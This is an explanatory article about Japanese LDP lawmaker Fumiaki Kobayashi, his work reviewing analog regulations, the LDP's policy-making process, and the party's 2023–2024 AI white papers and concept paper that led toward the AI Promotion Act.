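# Fumiaki Kobayashi and the Liberal Democratic Party's role in shaping Japan's AI law

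## Who Fumiaki Kobayashi is and how the LDP makes policy

Fumiaki Kobayashi (小林史明, born 1983) is a Japanese politician who has served since December 2012 in the House of Representatives, the more powerful lower house of Japan's parliament, the Diet. He represents the city of Fukuyama, in Hiroshima Prefecture, for the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), the conservative party that has led nearly every Japanese government since 1955. Most of his public work has focused on changing rules, especially "analog regulations", which require a person, a paper document or a physical visit where technology might work instead.

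In the same years, the LDP was working out what Japan should do about artificial intelligence. A party project team under another lawmaker, Masaaki Taira, published white papers on AI in 2023 and 2024, and in May 2025 the Diet passed the AI Promotion Act, the country's first general law on the subject. Fumiaki Kobayashi, a technology-minded LDP lawmaker known for rewriting rules, may have played a large part in this work, but judging that requires knowing which posts he held at the time and who in the LDP decides what. He is also easy to confuse with Takayuki Kobayashi (小林鷹之), a lawmaker from Chiba who in October 2025 became chair of the Policy Research Council, the LDP body that must approve a proposal before it becomes party policy. Takayuki Kobayashi is the one meant in headlines such as Jiji Press' *LDP Policy Head Kobayashi Seen Retaining Key Post in Reshuffle* (2026).

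### From corporate sales to the Diet

Kobayashi studied chemistry at Sophia University in Tokyo and in 2007 joined NTT Docomo, the NTT group's mobile-phone company, where he worked in corporate sales. He explained why he left in an October 2023 interview with the student newspaper Gakusei Shinbun, *Fumiaki Kobayashi, Member of the House of Representatives, Liberal Democratic Party*. He said a rule on the NTT group stopped the sales staff from proposing things they wanted to, and as a result they lost important customers several times. The rule dated back decades, to when NTT had the domestic market to itself. Kobayashi acknowledged that it may have worked then, but he thought that by the time he worked in sales it was making NTT less competitive internationally.

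Kobayashi concluded that he could either stay in the job and keep running into old rules or become one of the people who change them. Helping with an election for a month as a student had given him the idea of running for office, and he answered a public call for candidates. The LDP needed someone in Hiroshima's 7th district, which covered Fukuyama, because its previous candidate, Yoichi Miyazawa, had lost the seat in 2009 and moved to the upper house in 2010. In December 2012 Kobayashi beat the sitting member, Takashi Wada of the Democratic Party, by a solid margin. He has represented Fukuyama ever since, and his constituency became the 6th district in 2024.

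The NTT story is Kobayashi's own account, given more than a decade later in an interview that ends with him urging students to believe that rules can change. He named neither the rule nor the customers, so a reader cannot work out exactly what the rule prohibited or why. Japanese telecommunications law puts special limits on the NTT companies, which descend from a state monopoly, so that smaller carriers can compete with them. His description fits a rule of this kind, but that is a guess. If it was one, an NTT salesman occasionally losing a customer was roughly the intended result. The episode may well have happened as he tells it, but a rule that seemed outdated to people inside NTT could have seemed useful to a competitor, and the interview includes only his side.

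### Posts in government and party

Under Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga, who governed from September 2020 to October 2021, Kobayashi was a special adviser to a Cabinet Office minister and oversaw a project to promote vaccination, according to the profile that Gakusei Shinbun printed with the interview. The Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *List of State Ministers* (2021) shows him as State Minister for Digital and State Minister of Cabinet Office on 5 October 2021, the day after Fumio Kishida became prime minister.

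A state minister is a deputy minister, ranking below the cabinet minister who runs the ministry. (A "Minister of State" in official English, by contrast, is a full member of the cabinet.) Kobayashi spent his time in the digital post on the government's review of analog regulations. The Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *List of State Ministers* (2022) shows Masaki Ogushi in the post on 12 August 2022, so Kobayashi had left by then, after a little over ten months at most.

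Kobayashi then held a party post, which is harder to date because the government's lists cover only government jobs. In October 2023 Gakusei Shinbun introduced him as secretary-general of the LDP's New Capitalism Implementation Headquarters, the party body for Kishida's economic programme, and listed startups, the labour market and competition policy among his subjects. It is unclear when he started or stopped. TEAMZ's *Masaaki Taira*, a speaker profile from an events company, lists Taira as secretary-general of the same headquarters. Both are probably right, because "secretary-general" is used in English for more than one Japanese party title, and an LDP headquarters often has both a chief secretary and a head of its secretariat. Shinjiro Koizumi, later defence minister, became the headquarters' "Chief Secretary" in January 2025, according to shinjiro.info's *KOIZUMI Shinjiro Profile* (2026).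 By then Kobayashi was back in government and had most likely given up the party job. Koizumi's appointment doesn't establish when Kobayashi left, because Koizumi may have replaced Taira.

Kobayashi returned to government as State Minister of the Environment under Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba. The Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *List of State Ministers* (2024), dated 13 November, lists him in that post. He gave his inaugural address to the ministry's officials on 14 November (Ministry of the Environment, *Photo Report (November, 2024)*, 2024), and the ministry's *Resignation Addresses of Former State Ministers and Inaugural Addresses of State Ministers* has photographs of it. He said goodbye to the officials on 23 October 2025 (Ministry of the Environment, *Resignation addresses by former State Ministers and inaugural addresses*, 2025).

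The government drafted its AI bill between August 2024 and February 2025, and the Diet passed it that May. For the first three months of drafting, Kobayashi's last known post was at the New Capitalism headquarters. He was at the Environment Ministry from mid-November until after the bill became law. The ministry's *33rd General Meeting of the Central Environment Council* (2025) includes a picture of him at a meeting of that council, which advises on environmental policy, in February 2025, as the drafting ended.

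The AI bill came from the Cabinet Office (内閣府), which in a November 2024 table of ministers' duties put science and technology policy, the portfolio that produced the bill, under the minister Minoru Kiuchi. One person can hold posts in both the Environment Ministry and the Cabinet Office. Hiroshi Nakada, the other State Minister of the Environment, was also a State Minister of the Cabinet Office, where he dealt with nuclear disaster preparedness. Kobayashi had held such a double appointment in 2021, but in November 2024 he had only the environment title, so he had no formal place in the office that wrote the bill. He could still have talked to the people who wrote it, as any lawmaker can, but that would need separate evidence. Taira was in the cabinet, and his duties included regulatory reform.

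Kobayashi's most recent known post is again in the party, as chair of the LDP's Economy, Trade and Industry Division. The startup conference GRIC's *Meet Our Speakers* lists him in that role, responsible for party policy on industry, small firms, startups, trade and energy. The profile is undated, but it describes his environment post as finished, so it probably dates from after October 2025. It is unclear whether he kept the division post after the reshuffle of cabinet and party posts that Jiji Press expected for September 2026, but he clearly still holds his seat in the House.

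### How an LDP proposal becomes law

On paper, a Japanese law needs very little: the cabinet or a group of Diet members submits a bill, and the two houses pass it. In practice much of the arguing happens earlier, inside the LDP and mostly out of public view. An idea that starts in the party usually travels like this:

1. A project team or subcommittee takes up the subject. This is a small group of lawmakers who question officials, companies and researchers and then write a report. It can be quick. According to TEAMZ, Taira took over a project team on NFTs (tokens that record ownership of digital items) on 26 January 2022, and a white paper was out on 30 March. The witnesses can be eminent, too: for 自由民主党's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), the LDP's AI white paper of April 2026, a subcommittee heard Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind.

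2. The headquarters above the team adopts the report. In LDP usage a "headquarters" is a body for a theme that cuts across ministries, such as the digital society. Some of them answer directly to the party president. The lawmaker Yoshitaka Shindo describes one of these, the Japan Growth Strategy Headquarters, in his newsletter, shindo.gr.jp's *日本列島を、強く豊かに。* (2026). As its acting head he proposed a national budget that would move with wages and prices.

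3. The Policy Research Council approves it, and only now does the report count as LDP policy. The council has a division for roughly each ministry, plus a crowd of special committees. The encyclopedia article *Policy Research Council of the Liberal Democratic Party* has a list of them that runs from IT strategy and water to postal services and the age of majority. The council's chair is one of the party's four top officers, next to the secretary-general, the chair of the General Council and the election chief.

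4. The party takes the proposal to the prime minister, who is normally also the LDP's president. The prime minister can tell a ministry to get to work, put parts of the text into the government's yearly economic plan, or let it lie.

5. A ministry, or the Cabinet Office, drafts a bill. Officials do the writing, often after an expert panel has reported, and the Cabinet Legislation Bureau checks the wording against existing law.

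6. The cabinet adopts the bill unanimously and submits it to the Diet. For the AI Promotion Act the minister in charge was Kiuchi, and the headline of a profile of him, 日本時事新聞's *城内実日本成長戦略担当相はどんな人か* (2026), credits him with submitting it.

7. The Diet debates the bill in committee and then votes on it in each house. The LDP cannot always do this alone. After the election of October 2024 the party and its partner Komeito had no majority in the lower house, so the AI bill needed opposition votes.

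Between the fifth and sixth steps, the draft goes back to the party. The LDP division that corresponds to the ministry reviews it first, then the Policy Research Council, then the General Council, which by custom decides unanimously. The LDP has worked this way since the 1960s, and once the General Council has agreed, the party expects its members to vote for the bill. A coalition partner runs its own review. Government and party leaders also meet in person. The attendance list for one such meeting in July 2026, 内閣官房's *政府与党政策懇談会 名簿* (2026), shows the prime minister and the finance minister on the government's side, and the LDP's chief officers and the leaders of its present partner, Nippon Ishin, on the other.

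The influence of the party stages depends partly on the prime minister. Shinzo Abe and Suga kept more decisions in their own office, but Kishida promised a more consultative style when he took over in October 2021. The consultancy GR Japan's *New Kishida Cabinet*, written in his first days in office, predicted that this would move decisions back towards the party's traditional channels. The project team published both of its AI white papers while he was prime minister.

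A single lawmaker has the most influence as chair or drafter in a project team, as chair of a division when a bill comes back for review, or as the minister in charge. A state minister in another ministry has much less. The economy ministry's bills pass through Kobayashi's Economy, Trade and Industry Division, which gives the division real influence over them, but the AI Promotion Act had been law for months by the time he left the Environment Ministry.

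The chain also makes it hard to tell who wrote what. The cover of the 2026 white paper lists the party, the headquarters and the subcommittee. Other members may have changed a report before the Policy Research Council approves it, and the LDP as a whole is then responsible for it. A sentence in one of these papers is therefore poor evidence of a particular member's views, unless that member wrote it or has publicly backed it.

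Only a statute has to go through all seven steps. A ministry can publish guidelines for AI developers, or persuade companies to sign a voluntary pledge, without a vote in the Diet. These are forms of soft law, which carries no legal penalty. Hard law imposes binding duties that the state can enforce, such as a requirement to test a model before release, with a fine for companies that don't. Soft law is faster to write and easier to revise when the technology changes, but a company that ignores it risks little more than its reputation. A statute can also work much like soft law for companies if it sets out aims, gives the government tasks and asks companies to cooperate, but doesn't punish those that decline.

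## Kobayashi's position: change rules that keep technology out

Kobayashi argues for changing rules that he considers out of date. In his interview with Gakusei Shinbun, he traced many of Japan's systems to the Meiji Restoration of 1868 or to the years after the Second World War, when nobody had the internet and only certain people could do certain jobs. The postwar systems also assumed that the economy and the population would keep growing. A rule that requires someone to inspect a riverbank in person is easier to follow when the number of workers grows every year. Japan's workforce is now shrinking, and a camera can often be used for the inspection instead.

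He also sees this as a matter of fairness. He wants people to have the same opportunities regardless of their age, sex, disability or where they live, and a rule that requires people to appear in person is harder on those who live far away or can't easily travel.

Kobayashi gave the best reason for changing the rules together, rather than one at a time as each becomes a nuisance, when he spoke to land ministry officials in March 2022. He acknowledged that amending a law just to fix one phrase is a lot of work, so he offered them a single bill that would carry many such changes. Without such a bill, an official who privately thinks a visual check is out of date has little reason to spend a year getting rid of it. The same few requirements also recur across thousands of provisions, so a decision about one provision can often apply to the others.

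Kobayashi told the students that each old rule has its own background, and that the people who made it feel completely rejected if someone suddenly announces that it will change. So he first talks to likely opponents and to businesses that work under the rule, asks what it protects, and tries to keep that protection while changing the method. This makes his position harder to attack. Because he agrees that safety matters, a ministry that wants to keep a visual inspection has to explain what a person on the spot adds.

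### The seal as evidence

His main example is the seal, the carved stamp that Japanese people and companies press onto documents instead of signing them. In 2020, when the pandemic made it unrealistic to go to the office to stamp paper, the government moved to end the use of seals in administrative procedures. Kobayashi said that "we" reviewed every law requiring a seal in a single committee meeting. By his account, electronic contract services then became available and their market quadrupled in three years, "just by eliminating the single word 'seal.'"

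Taken literally, that last sentence is false, and he presumably meant the market. That claim is hard to assess too, because he gave no figures, starting year or source. A small market can easily quadruple, and during the pandemic companies with staff at home had good reason to sign contracts online whatever the ministries did. The reform he described covered paperwork with the government, but electronic contract services get much of their business from contracts between companies. Japanese law didn't generally require a seal on those contracts even before the reform. Companies used seals out of habit and because a stamped contract was useful in court.

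The reform may still have helped, since a government that gives up its own seals makes it easier for a cautious company to do the same. How much it helped is unclear without the market's growth before 2020 for comparison. The example is better evidence for his other point, that a government can change many rules at once if it decides to.

### From seals to ten thousand provisions

Kobayashi said the seals made him wonder how many other rules of this kind existed. To find them, he said, he "created" the Digital Extraordinary Administrative Research Committee, or Digital Rincho, when Kishida took office. The Rincho was a government body under the prime minister, and Kobayashi, as state minister, chaired the working group where ministries had to explain their rules.

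The Digital Agency, the government body for digital policy, describes the review of analogue rules in *アナログ規制の見直しに係る取組の概要について* (2024). The government established the Rincho in November 2021 and a month later adopted a set of "digital principles", the first of which favours digital processing and automation over paper, visual checks and physical presence. The Rincho then sorted the rules that conflicted with these principles into seven types. In June 2022 it adopted a plan to check more than 40,000 laws and other instruments against the principles between July 2022 and June 2025. In October 2022 it brought the deadline forward to June 2024, and in December it set a timetable for each of nearly 10,000 provisions.

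Kobayashi had left the post by August 2022. The working group's hearings and the June plan came during his tenure, but the faster deadline and the timetable came under his successor.

The table gives the seven types, with counts from the Digital Agency's *アナログ規制見直しに関する取組の進捗状況等について* (2025). They cover laws, orders and ministry notices.

| Type of rule | What it requires | Needed revision | Revised by 30 September 2025 |
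|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | A person goes to the place and checks or watches by eye | 1,998 | 1,976 |
| On-site audit | A person visits to check documents or buildings | 141 | 141 |
| Periodic inspection | Someone tests or measures at fixed intervals | 1,173 | 1,162 |
| Resident or dedicated staff | A person stays on site, or holds only one job | 1,020 | 1,020 |
| In-person training | Trainees attend a course face to face | 597 | 585 |
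| Posted notices | A business or office displays a paper at a set place | 865 | 780 |
| Viewing in person | People visit an office to read public records | 1,291 | 1,280 |

The reviewers added rules that name floppy disks or similar media, and some requests from business. They found 12,205 provisions, decided that 4,043 needed no change, and had revised 8,017 of the other 8,162. By April 2026 they had revised 8,038, or 98%, according to the Digital Agency's *The Digital System Reform Review committee (10th Meeting)* (2026). Officials expected to reach 99.7% by the end of May, when a change to the rules on public notices would take effect. The agency announced another round of results in August 2026 and stopped updating its public tracker in September, according to its *Review of analog regulations Status Dashboard*.

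Very little of this needed legislation, because ministries could revise most of the provisions through orders, guidelines or notices. The omnibus law of June 2023 (Act No. 63) dealt with the remainder, mainly rules on posted notices and floppy disks. It also made the policy permanent by requiring the state to keep its rules from blocking effective use of new technology, and the Digital Agency to publish which technologies could replace which kinds of check. The agency also screens every government bill for new analog rules. It allows some, such as in-person surprise inspections of suspected offenders, who could destroy evidence if the inspection were remote.

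A rule can count as "revised" after only a modest change. In September 2023, for instance, officials issued a notice that managers of care services may work from home as long as the management of the service doesn't suffer. Such clarifications can matter, because people on site often stop when they read the word "visual" and aren't sure whether a drone counts. But a notice doesn't provide the money to buy a drone. In the minutes of a Digital Agency panel from December 2025, an agency official, Masatoshi Kawano, conceded that reaching 98% would not by itself bring much benefit to the people doing the work. Masakazu Masujima, a lawyer on the panel, had heard from the field that some tools were so inaccurate that people ended up doing the job by hand.

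### Three phases on a riverbank

The Rincho graded rules by how much of the job they left to a person. In phase 1 a person inspects. In phase 2 a person still makes the judgement but can do so remotely, using data from cameras or sensors. In phase 3 a machine makes the judgement. Many rules fell into a subdivision of phase 1, labelled 1-②, for rules that neither banned technology nor clearly allowed it.

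River levees are one example. Land ministry officials described them to Kobayashi's working group on 10 March 2022. According to the minutes, the state and the prefectures look after some 56,000 kilometres of levee, mostly earth banks covered with grass or concrete. The River Act has required inspections since 2013.

In phase 1, people walk the bank looking for cracks. They measure and photograph any they find and write down the location, traditionally in a paper ledger. On state-run rivers, they do this before the flood season starts in June, again in August or September, and after strong earthquakes.

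In phase 2, aircraft or drones scan the bank with lasers to produce a three-dimensional model. Software subtracts an earlier scan from the new one and colours the places where the surface has bulged or sunk. An engineer then interprets the colours. The ministry could already do roughly this in 2022.

AI is used mainly in phase 3. The ministry wanted to use image analysis for the first diagnosis, such as whether a new lump beside the river was rubbish or illegally dumped soil, and to send people only where the analysis found something. It drew up a first guideline for this in March 2022 and had already begun trials on state-run rivers. Even in this phase, a person would handle the doubtful cases.

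The legal change was small by comparison, since the River Act didn't need amending. The obstacle was a ministry guideline that still said inspection was visual "as a basis", although staff were already using newer methods. The ministry agreed to rewrite it and to publish a catalogue of usable technologies. Under the government's timetable, the provision moves from phase 1-② to phase 3 by March 2023 through notices and guidelines alone.

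That date is less impressive than it looks, because the phases measure what a rule permits or expects, and the technology may be years behind. In its later checks on new bills, the Digital Agency defined phase 2 as a rule under which people can use digital technology, and phase 3 as one under which they normally do. Neither definition requires a machine that can judge a levee. In one case, the agriculture ministry reached phase 3 by abolishing a periodic survey.

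### What the ministries objected to

Kobayashi opened the March meeting by telling the working group not to press ministries "one-sidedly" for changes. He wanted the ministries to end up reviewing their own rules. The group met in private so that officials could speak frankly, and it published the minutes afterwards. He asked the officials whether the obstacle was safety, money or the difficulty of amending a law.

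When discussing rivers, Kobayashi asked the central question: is an image good enough if it shows roughly what the eye would see? The official replied that it basically was, except that grass sometimes hides the surface and someone has to push it aside. Kobayashi answered that a scan of the whole bank could be better than a person looking at it piece by piece. He was probably right about bulges, but his answer didn't deal with cracks hidden under long grass.

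The officials in charge of parks were more cautious. Japan has about 110,000 city parks, where children climb on the equipment. Inspectors can fence off a dangerous swing as soon as they find it, and they tap trees to check for rot. Kobayashi asked how long the river ministry's technology projects ran. When he was told two or three years, he suggested that the parks officials do the same. If the budget fell short, he said, "let's work on it together".

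Building inspections posed the hardest problem. Inspectors carry out around 500,000 completion inspections a year. If an inspector misses a fault, people may die in a fire, and the inspector faces punishment. The housing officials would consider letting an inspector direct an assistant by video, but they thought it might take longer than going in person. They knew of no AI that could apply so many different standards to so many different designs, and they worried that the images might not be genuine. The minutes record no reply from Kobayashi, but Katsunori Nemoto of the business federation Keidanren pointed out that human inspectors miss things too. Katsuya Uenoyama, who runs the AI company PKSHA Technology, had said earlier in the meeting that pattern recognition can never be 100% accurate, so ministries need to record how well people do the job now and compare.

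That seems the right test. It stops a ministry from rejecting a machine for being imperfect, but it also means that nobody should approve one before measuring how often human inspectors make mistakes. The housing officials said they did not routinely keep data or photographs from visual inspections. A better error rate also doesn't settle who is to blame when the machine is wrong. For an AI to pass a building on its own, the law would need to settle that and define "inspect" more broadly.

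Plants that burn fuel pellets made from rubbish must check by eye that the pellets haven't crumbled, because the powder can heat up and catch fire. The Environment Ministry could cite explosions at one such plant in Mie Prefecture that had killed or injured seven people, but it agreed to test AI-equipped cameras. Tatsuhiko Inatani, a law professor at Kyoto University, wondered whether people could judge this well by eye and suggested adding other sensors. The ministry also said that, at waste plants more generally, only a visit would reveal a bad smell. At the end, the deputy chair passed on Kobayashi's reply that smell sensors exist.

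The property-tax case fits his theory least well. The tax law refers to surveying property "on the ground", but the government had told municipalities in 1993 that aerial photographs were acceptable, and more than 90% of them used such photographs. Between July 2020 and February 2021, the city of Maebashi and three others tested AI on the photographs. It misclassified houses as greenhouses and paved road as farmland, and none of the four had adopted it by the time of the meeting. The obstacle was the AI's accuracy rather than the rule, since mistakes would have led to wrong tax bills.

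Later tests suggest that this was not unusual. By September 2024, ministries had identified 586 provisions for which the technology might need testing before the rule could be changed. They had finished tests for 326, and found that the technology worked for 232 and didn't for 94. At the Environment Ministry, failures outnumbered successes 79 to 60. AI has improved a great deal since then, so some of the failures would probably pass today, but the results still show that the ministries had some grounds for their doubts in 2022.

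As the meeting closed, Kobayashi said that the ministries there were receptive, and that the group would need to think about how to talk to those that called change too difficult. He advised the group to stay close to them and "warm them up".

### AI inside government

Government offices are also short of people, and Kobayashi complains that they duplicate work. He told Gakusei Shinbun that his next task was "eliminating the fragmented state of the national and local governments". Japan had decentralised on the assumption that there would always be more people to do the work, so each local government now does the same jobs separately. He wants the national government to handle whatever it can centrally, so that each region can concentrate on what it needs.

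The review of analog rules illustrates the problem. Japan has 1,788 local governments, many with hundreds of ordinances and regulations, and each has to search them for the same kinds of clause. Searching by hand took weeks or months. In 2025 the Digital Agency gave them all a tool that does it in about a day, and in March 2026 it published sample prompts for using generative AI to draft the changes. By the end of that month, 34% of local governments had finished their reviews or were working on them, up from 23% a year earlier. But the state can't simply order a town to rewrite its ordinances, and some differences between towns have good reasons. Officials on a remote island, for example, may know about every new house without buying aerial photographs or AI to analyze them.

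Kobayashi's argument is about who should do the work, and he didn't mention AI when he made it. He doesn't discuss generative AI for officials in either the interview or the March 2022 minutes.

The government's main effort in that area is Gennai, a generative AI system that the Digital Agency built for its own staff and opened to all of them in May 2025. It offers chat, translation, and tools for official work, such as one that searches past answers to the Diet. Kobayashi had left the agency almost three years earlier, and its reports on Gennai don't mention him, so the results shouldn't be credited to him.

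In the first three months, about 950 of the agency's 1,200 staff used Gennai, more than 65,000 times in total, according to the Digital Agency's *デジタル庁職員による生成AIの利用実績* (2025). More than 150 people used it at least 100 times, while about 170 stopped after fewer than five uses. Half of the officials at section-chief level never used it. In a survey that 110 staff answered, 87 said it made their work more efficient, though staff who liked the tool may have been more likely to respond. Others complained of outdated models, missing sources and false answers stated as fact.

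The government expanded Gennai anyway. In May 2026 it began a trial meant for about 180,000 officials across all ministries, and by 29 May around 100,000 of them had access, according to the Digital Agency's *ガバメントAI源内の展開状況* (2026). One of Gennai's tools looks for analog regulations. Probably far fewer officials use Gennai than have access to it. Even at the Digital Agency, about a fifth of the staff didn't try it in the first three months.

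## What the LDP's AI project team proposed in 2023 and 2024

The LDP's AI project team published its first AI white paper in April 2023, two years before the Digital Agency opened Gennai to its staff. The white paper proposed that ministries try generative AI on draft answers to the Diet, minutes and incomplete application forms. Before the second white paper came out a year later, a group of outside experts drew up an outline for a law that would have put binding duties on the largest AI developers.

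### The team and the people it heard

The party set up the Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AIs on 3 February 2023, about two months after the release of ChatGPT. Masaaki Taira chaired the team, which belonged to the party's digital society headquarters under Takuya Hirai. Akihisa Shiozaki was its secretary-general (Nikkei, 2023). Kwaak (2026), in *Japan not seeking domestic AI replacement of US foundation models*, called Shiozaki an architect of the party's AI policy. That description fits his role, since a project team's secretary-general usually organises the hearings and the text, but the papers don't attribute passages to individual lawmakers.

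The team held seven hearings by 23 March 2023 and had a draft of its *AIホワイトペーパー* (2023) a week later. The witnesses included University of Tokyo AI professor Yutaka Matsuo, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony's computer science laboratory, and Microsoft Japan. A working group of four lawyers and a McKinsey consultant helped sort the issues and write the paper.

An annex to the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024) lists 33 more meetings between April 2023 and March 2024. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attended the first. Jensen Huang of the chip company NVIDIA attended in December, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI, spoke in March. Most of the other witnesses came from technology companies, ministries, universities, banks and local governments. The list includes no trade union, consumer group or association of artists, although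 the team named job losses and copyright among the public's worries.

The 2023 paper became party policy in the usual way, through approval by the Policy Research Council. Taira announced the approval, according to a party news item that nishio (2023) reposted in machine translation in *AI/web3PT proposes to Prime Minister Kishida to formulate a national strategy*. The team gave the paper to Kishida on 9 May 2023. It is unclear whether the council also approved the 2024 paper.

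None of these documents names Kobayashi, so it is unknown whether he took part in the team's work. The 2023 draft names the chair, the witnesses and the working group, the 2024 paper names the witnesses, and the party's news item names Taira and Hirai, but none of them lists the lawmakers who belonged to the team. He could have attended its meetings, because the team wrote both papers between his two spells as a state minister.

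### The April 2023 white paper

In its 30 March draft, which may differ in places from the final text, the team began by pointing out that Japan had published an AI strategy each year from 2019 to 2022, but that for 2023 the government planned only a chapter in a broader innovation plan. The team wanted a new national strategy and a central body to coordinate AI policy. To show that Japan was behind, it noted that authors in Japan had written 1.5% of the papers submitted to a leading computer-vision conference the year before, compared with 45% for China and 21% for the United States.

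The team was particularly interested in foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Many experts had told it that Japan could not easily build a competitive one in the short term using only its own resources, so it recommended building products on foreign models while continuing to fund basic research at home. It also wanted the state to expand the computing power that companies and universities could share, and to supply more Japanese data, partly because foreign image generators had trouble producing convincing pictures of Japan.

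The team thought government should be an early customer for AI. Besides the pilot projects, it proposed a support team to help ministries adopt the technology, and easier access to special economic zones for towns that wanted to use AI in only one or two fields. It also recommended that small firms move to cloud computing faster and that larger ones have a chief digital officer.

The chapter on regulation departed furthest from existing policy. Since 2019 Japan had relied on guidelines for AI in general, with binding rules only in fields such as medicine and transport. The team identified three groups of serious risk that other countries were considering laws to address:

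- Harm to human rights, health or safety, for example through crime, mass surveillance or products that exploit children.
- Threats to national security, including military use, cyberattacks and leaks of data or technology abroad.
- Interference in democracy, such as foreign meddling in elections or deepfakes of politicians.

The team also mentioned biased results and the "plausible lies" that language models can produce, but its main argument for considering legislation was that AI products cross borders and the leading models were mostly Western. It expected that the risks of keeping a framework completely different from those of Europe and America would eventually outweigh the benefits. This is a reasonable argument for compatible rules, but it would be much weaker if Europe and America decided not to regulate AI.

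The team recommended that the government examine which areas needed measures, including legal regulation. It didn't propose any specific duty for AI companies, and it warned that legislation alone could not keep up with the technology.

A year later the team called this paper "The Big Bang of AI in Japan" and said most of its proposals had been carried out. It cited the government's new AI Strategy Council, money for computing power, and the Hiroshima AI Process, in which the G7 countries agreed on principles and a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The paper's credit for the council is doubtful, because Cabinet Office officials were already briefing the team on it on 11 May 2023, two days after Kishida received the paper. The officials may have acted on the April text before the formal handover, or they may have been planning a council anyway.

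The party had a better claim to credit for the AI Safety Institute. Its digital headquarters issued an emergency proposal on AI safety in December 2023, and the government then set up the institute to work on ways of testing models. According to the team, the institute followed the proposal.

### The February 2024 concept paper

The most detailed plan for hard law came from outside the Diet. Tonomura, Okada, Ikegai and colleagues (2024) outlined a "Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI" in *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案*. The group, four lawyers and a law professor who were volunteers in the project team's working group, presented the outline to the team on 16 February 2024. *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it as an LDP concept paper, which makes it sound more official than it was, because the party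 hadn't adopted it at this stage.

The project team feared that Japan would be the only major player without binding rules for the most powerful models, and described two ways this could go wrong. In the first, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima process offers its model in Japan, and the government knows nothing about the model's training data or security. In the second, an American model causes an accident, and its developer deals first with the American and European authorities because they can demand answers. Japan finds out later and in less detail.

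The second scenario is more persuasive, since a legal power to demand information would address it directly. The first is harder to solve by law because a foreign company with no office or assets in Japan might ignore a Japanese order, and the drafters hadn't yet settled how far the law should apply outside Japan.

Under the outline, the state would designate developers of foundation models above a certain scale and with certain purposes. The drafters had not settled the threshold, which might depend on the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the training data, or whether the model was for general use. They also had not decided whether companies would have to report themselves or the state would identify them. Small models and startups were not the target, according to *Publishing of a working draft* (2024) by the Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute, whose law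 firm had a lawyer in the 2023 working group.

A designated developer would have to set up systems for seven things:

1. Testing the model for safety in especially risky areas, both internally and with outsiders. This includes red-team tests, in which people try to make the model misbehave.
2. Sharing information about risks with other companies and the government.
3. Protecting unpublished model weights, the values a model has learned in training, against theft.
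4. Having third parties find and report weaknesses.
5. Telling users when they are dealing with generative AI.
6. Publishing what the model can do and where its limits are.
7. Supporting research on the risks of AI to society.

These came almost directly from pledges that 15 AI companies had made to the US government in 2023. The draft left out only an eighth pledge, to develop AI that helps solve society's problems. Most of the work should therefore have been familiar to companies that had made the pledges, and the main change was that Japan could check it.

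The statute would state the seven duties in general terms, and companies or industry bodies would write the detailed standards. Japan already used a version of this approach, known as co-regulation, for large digital platforms. It allows the standards to change without a new law, but it also lets companies help decide how strict their own obligations are. The drafters considered involving other interested parties too.

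Developers would report regularly to the state or to a body such as the AI Safety Institute. The state would review the reports, publish its assessment and, where necessary, ask for corrections. After a breach or an incident, it could demand further information and inspect the company's premises. It could also impose fines and criminal penalties, but the draft doesn't set the amounts. The draft is also inconsistent about what a company could be punished for. The slide on penalties covers failures to report and breaches of orders, while the summary at the end covers breaches of "duties" in general. Under the slide's wording, a company that skipped a safety test but reported this honestly might face no penalty until the state ordered it to act.

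### The April 2024 white paper

The team published its second white paper on 11 April 2024. The English summary of the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2024* (2024) sets the aim of making Japan the "world's most AI-friendly country", with "the easiest AI R&D and implementation". Much of the paper is about how to achieve this. The team wanted more data centres and electricity, a successor to the supercomputer Fugaku that could also run AI well, and a support programme for AI startups. It concentrated on fields where it thought Japan was strong, such as cars, robots and materials.

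The team described safety as part of the same effort, because people are more willing to use technology they trust. It expected rigid rules to become outdated, so it proposed that companies normally assess and reduce their own risks using government guidelines. It would limit binding law to the "minimum necessary". Its list of risks had grown since 2023 to include data poisoning (tampering with the material a model learns from), dependence on AI, and the possibility, raised by experts, that people might lose control of a future general AI.

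The team supported hard law more firmly in the third chapter than in the first. In the first, it says only that Japan needs to consider minimum legal measures for AI with extremely large risks. In the third, it says some minimum legal duties on safety and transparency are necessary, and it formally recommends that the government create a legal framework based on the ideas in the concept paper. The recommendation is the stronger evidence of what the team wanted, but it left the government to work out which models the law would cover and what their developers would have to do.

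The annex reprints the concept paper's outline, including the fines and criminal penalties. The team endorsed the "ideas" but still called the outline a tentative proposal by volunteers, so the annex does not clearly show that the team had adopted every item.

| | White paper, April 2023 | Concept paper, February 2024 | White paper, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Project team, with outside help | Four lawyers and a professor | Project team |
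| Who gets new legal duties | Nobody yet | Designated developers of large foundation models | Developers of models with "extremely high risks" |
| What they must do | Government to study where law is needed | Seven duties and regular reports | Minimum duties on safety and transparency, details open |
| Penalty | None proposed | Fines and criminal penalties, amounts open | None in the recommendations |

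The five people who wrote the concept paper also had a route into government that didn't depend on the party, because three of them sat on official AI panels by August 2024. Okada was on the AI Strategy Council, and Ikegai and Tonomura were on the study group that would consider legislation, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024).

### Removing a barrier and setting a limit

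Both white papers support the review of analog regulations that Kobayashi had worked on as state minister. In 2023 the team wanted ministries to share the results of technology tests, so that a success in one place could help change rules elsewhere. In 2024 it suggested trial environments for adapting rules to AI. This overlap doesn't show that Kobayashi was involved. The Digital Agency, which was running the review, had spoken at two of the team's hearings in February 2023, one of them about regulation.

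Kobayashi's work on seals and inspections doesn't show whether he supported the concept paper. The analog review deals with existing rules that prevent machines from replacing human inspectors, while the concept paper concerns companies that are free to release powerful models unless officials act. Someone can easily want drones to inspect levees and also want the developer of a powerful model to test it for dangerous uses.

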